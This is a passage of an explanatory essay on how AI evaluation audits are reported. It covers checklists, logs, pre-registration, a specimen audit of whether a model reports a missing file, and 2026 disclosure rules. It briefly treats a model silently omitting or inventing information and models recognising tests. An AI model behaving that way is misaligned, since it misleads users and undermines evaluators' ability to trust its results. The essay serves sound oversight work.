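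One such technical checklist covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report, among other things, the model version, the safeguards switched on during testing, the grading method, the number of runs, a sample question and what result would prove their conclusion wrong. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three reports failed seven of the criteria, including those for the sample question and the result that would prove the conclusion wrong.

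One of their examples shows how much a technical detail such as question format can matter. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct choice per question, which suggests no progress. When the test's developer, SecureBio, used its recommended format, in which the model has to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A report that followed STREAM would make that difference visible. But STREAM covers only how a test is reported, not whether the test was good, and its checklist has no question about who paid the testers.

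If the auditor publishes the log, readers can regrade the answers, recalculate the score and look for patterns that the auditor missed. Inspect, a testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute, records each run and includes a viewer for reading the results. Reuel and colleagues use a shared format, and people can convert records from Inspect and similar programs into it. Reuel and colleagues' website has a plain-language view for policymakers and a detailed one for researchers. Readers still can't find runs that the auditor never recorded, or tell whether the provider had seen the tasks.

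In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose pre-registration, in which evaluators register their goals, design and planned analysis before the test, then report and justify every departure from the plan. Most countries already require something similar for clinical trials. Pre-registration exposes an auditor who switches to a more flattering measure after seeing the results, but not one who tried the test privately before registering it. Adaptive probing is harder to register because the auditor doesn't know the later questions in advance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, offers a partial solution in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators who refine a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Pre-registration seems to be rare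 in AI testing. Reuel and colleagues' collection contained no link to a registered plan for any of its 635 tests, although the collection's data field for such links is new, so some plans may exist elsewhere.

Financial auditors publish a report and also keep a private file, known as the working papers. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for this file. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on December 15, 2026, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work must be able to understand from the file what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The auditors must keep evidence that contradicts their conclusion and record disagreements within the team. They must also identify the items they sampled, for example every 40th invoice starting with number 452. They have 14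 days after releasing the report to complete the file. After that, they may add notes that are dated and explained, but they may not delete anything, and they must keep the file for seven years.

These would be good rules for AI auditors too. A competent stranger reading the missing-file audit's working papers should be able to see why the auditor treated four silences as technical errors. If the papers don't explain it, the auditor's later recollection isn't enough, because under the American standard an oral explanation alone is not persuasive evidence that auditors did the work. These rules help outsiders less, because inspectors and other reviewers read working papers but the public normally does not.

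### The items and the doubts they answer

None of these formats covers everything, but together they suggest what an auditor should put in a report.

| Item | The doubt it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings, standing instructions and tools | The auditor may have tested something that customers don't use |
| All runs, with a reason for every exclusion | The auditor may have dropped bad results |
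| The stopping rule | The auditor may have stopped at a flattering moment |
| How the auditor chose the questions, and who saw them | The provider may have prepared for them, or they may be unlike real work |
| Grading rules, and answers that readers can regrade | The grader may have been too lenient |
| The auditor's access and time | The auditor may have had little chance of finding a fault |
| Who chose and paid the auditor | The auditor may have wanted to please the provider |
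| What the provider read, changed or could block | The provider may have softened the findings |
| Proof of origin, such as signatures or attestation | Somebody may have invented the answers or used another model |
| Which claims rest on judgement, and whose | Readers may mistake an opinion for a measurement |

### A specimen report

A report on the missing-file audit can cover all ten items in less than a page. The details below are invented, except for the result, which comes from the earlier example of a committed audit.

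> Example-4, in the version of October 12, told the user that a file was missing in 283 of 300 tasks, or 94% (plausible range 91% to 96%). It failed to do so in 14, and the auditor also counted three crashed runs as failures. The pass mark was 275. The auditor used an ordinary customer account for three weeks, with a temperature of 1, the provider's default instructions and a tool for reading files, but did not have the model's weights or any internal documents. After 120 exploratory tasks, which appear in a separate log, the auditor registered a plan for 300 new ones. A public randomness beacon selected them from a program that the auditor had not shown to the provider. The main log contains every run. A language model graded the answers by the attached rules, and two people who regraded 60 randomly chosen answers disagreed with it on one. The provider chose the auditor and paid a fixed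 fee in advance. It read a draft and corrected one date, but could not block publication. The provider signed all 297 completed answers. All the tasks involve office documents. Based on two people's reading of 40 replies, the auditor believes that the model did not recognise the tasks as tests. The findings expire when the provider changes the model or its default instructions.

If the crashes count as silences, the result gives the auditor a likelihood ratio of about 360,000 to 1 in favour of a true rate of 95% over one of 85%. But as in the earlier calculations, an outsider's likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the probability that the result would have looked like this whatever the model was like.

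Suppose that an outsider who sees only the headline figure assigns these probabilities:

- 10% that the auditor dropped runs or stopped at a convenient point;
- 5% that the provider knew the tasks;
- 8% that the grading was too lenient;
- 4% that pressure from the provider distorted the result;
- 3% that somebody invented the answers or used another model.

The total is 30% if no two of these happened together. The table shows how the doubt might shrink as the auditor adds items, for an outsider who began with even odds on the model. The percentages are illustrative guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

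| Added to the report | Doubt left | Highest possible ratio | Highest confidence in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure only | 30% | 3.3 | 77% |
| All runs, exclusions and the stopping rule | 24% | 4.2 | 81% |
| How the auditor chose the tasks, and who saw them | 22% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Grading rules and the answers | 15% | 6.7 | 87% |
| Access, payment and the provider's edits | 13% | 7.7 | 88% |
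| Registered plan, beacon and tamper-evident log | 8% | 12.5 | 93% |
| Signed answers | 6% | 16.7 | 94% |

Even an unsupported statement that no run is missing helps, because some auditors who would leave out a bad result would not lie about it. In this example, the statement reduces the doubt about dropped runs from 10% to 4%, and the registered plan and tamper-evident log reduce it to 1%. Publishing the answers removes the most doubt (seven percentage points) because readers can check the grading themselves. Signatures remove only two points, but they raise the limit on the ratio by a third because little other doubt remains. Even with all these measures, an outsider who began at 100 to 1 against the model would end at 6 to 1 against.

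Disclosure can also reduce confidence. If the log showed that the auditor had excluded 40 runs without giving reasons, a cautious reader would count them all as failures to report the missing file. The model would then have reported it in 283 of 340 tasks, or 83%, which is too few to support a claim of more than 85%.

Some items don't affect these odds but specify what the odds apply to. For example, a customer whose model works on long software projects can learn from the specimen's last paragraph that the audit did not test that kind of work.

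### The costs of full disclosure

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be fully open by default but withhold a large part of their question sets. Published questions soon lose their value as a test, and developers can also use them to write similar training material. The paper also advises against publishing dangerous material, such as working methods for getting round a model's safeguards. Evaluators can give more detail to trusted bodies such as governments, and tell the developer about weaknesses it needs to fix.

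Trade secrets need similar treatment. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full text to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. Auditors who build tasks from real users' files also risk exposing private information, such as names or medical details. Invented files avoid this, but the model may more easily recognise them as a test.

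These are good reasons to withhold the text of a task or an answer, but rarely to withhold the number of runs, failures and exclusions, because those counts don't help anyone build a weapon or copy a model. A provider that wants to hide the counts is more likely protecting its reputation. Auditors should also mark each redaction and give the reason, so readers can see how much is missing.

An auditor can avoid leaking test questions by publishing a fingerprint of the log immediately and the log itself after retiring the tasks. By the time outsiders can read the log, the provider may have replaced the model. Still, knowing that readers will eventually see the log gives the auditor more reason to be honest. Delayed release does not help with material that will be just as dangerous when the log is released.

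If the log contains dangerous material, a second auditor can open the sealed log. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the first auditor dropped runs, and that the second auditor would discover and report this 80% of the time. If the second auditor confirms the report, the outsider's estimated chance of dropped runs falls to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. The benefit is smaller if the provider chose both auditors.

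The log may also be too long for outsiders to read in full. If each of the 300 tasks produces 4,096 tokens, the log runs to roughly 900,000 words, which would take about 60 hours to read. Outsiders can instead read a random sample, provided that they or a public randomness beacon choose it after the auditor has sealed the log. Reading 60 of the 300 runs takes about 12 hours. If the grader wrongly passed 15 answers, the sample has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If the grader wrongly passed only three, the chance falls to 49%, but three errors would change the score by only one percentage point.

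### What the rules require in 2026

Most rules on AI testing cover much less than the specimen report does. In 2025, Staufer and colleagues checked 21 laws, standards and company policies. Only eight required or recommended disclosures about the integrity of the audit, such as who selected and paid the auditors, and only two covered the auditors' access and resources.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require them to list every run, explain when testing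 stopped or reveal what they paid the evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, is due to take effect in January 2027.

In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models one way to meet their legal duties. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code's third appendix requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal validity (the result does not come from a flaw in the test) and external validity (the result holds under real conditions). Providers that sign the code send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. The reports must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples show what a test was like but are too few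 to check its grading. If a grader had wrongly passed 15 of 300 answers, five random samples would include at least one of those answers only 23% of the time.

Other guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sets out draft practices for testing language models and was open for comment until March 31. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney proposes a common reporting standard for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code, covering the risks of models that companies use internally before release.

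The Californian and European rules focus on catastrophic or large-scale risks, which would not normally include a model inventing sales figures for a missing spreadsheet. The provider in the missing-file audit could therefore publish only the headline figure, or nothing, unless its contract with the auditor required more.
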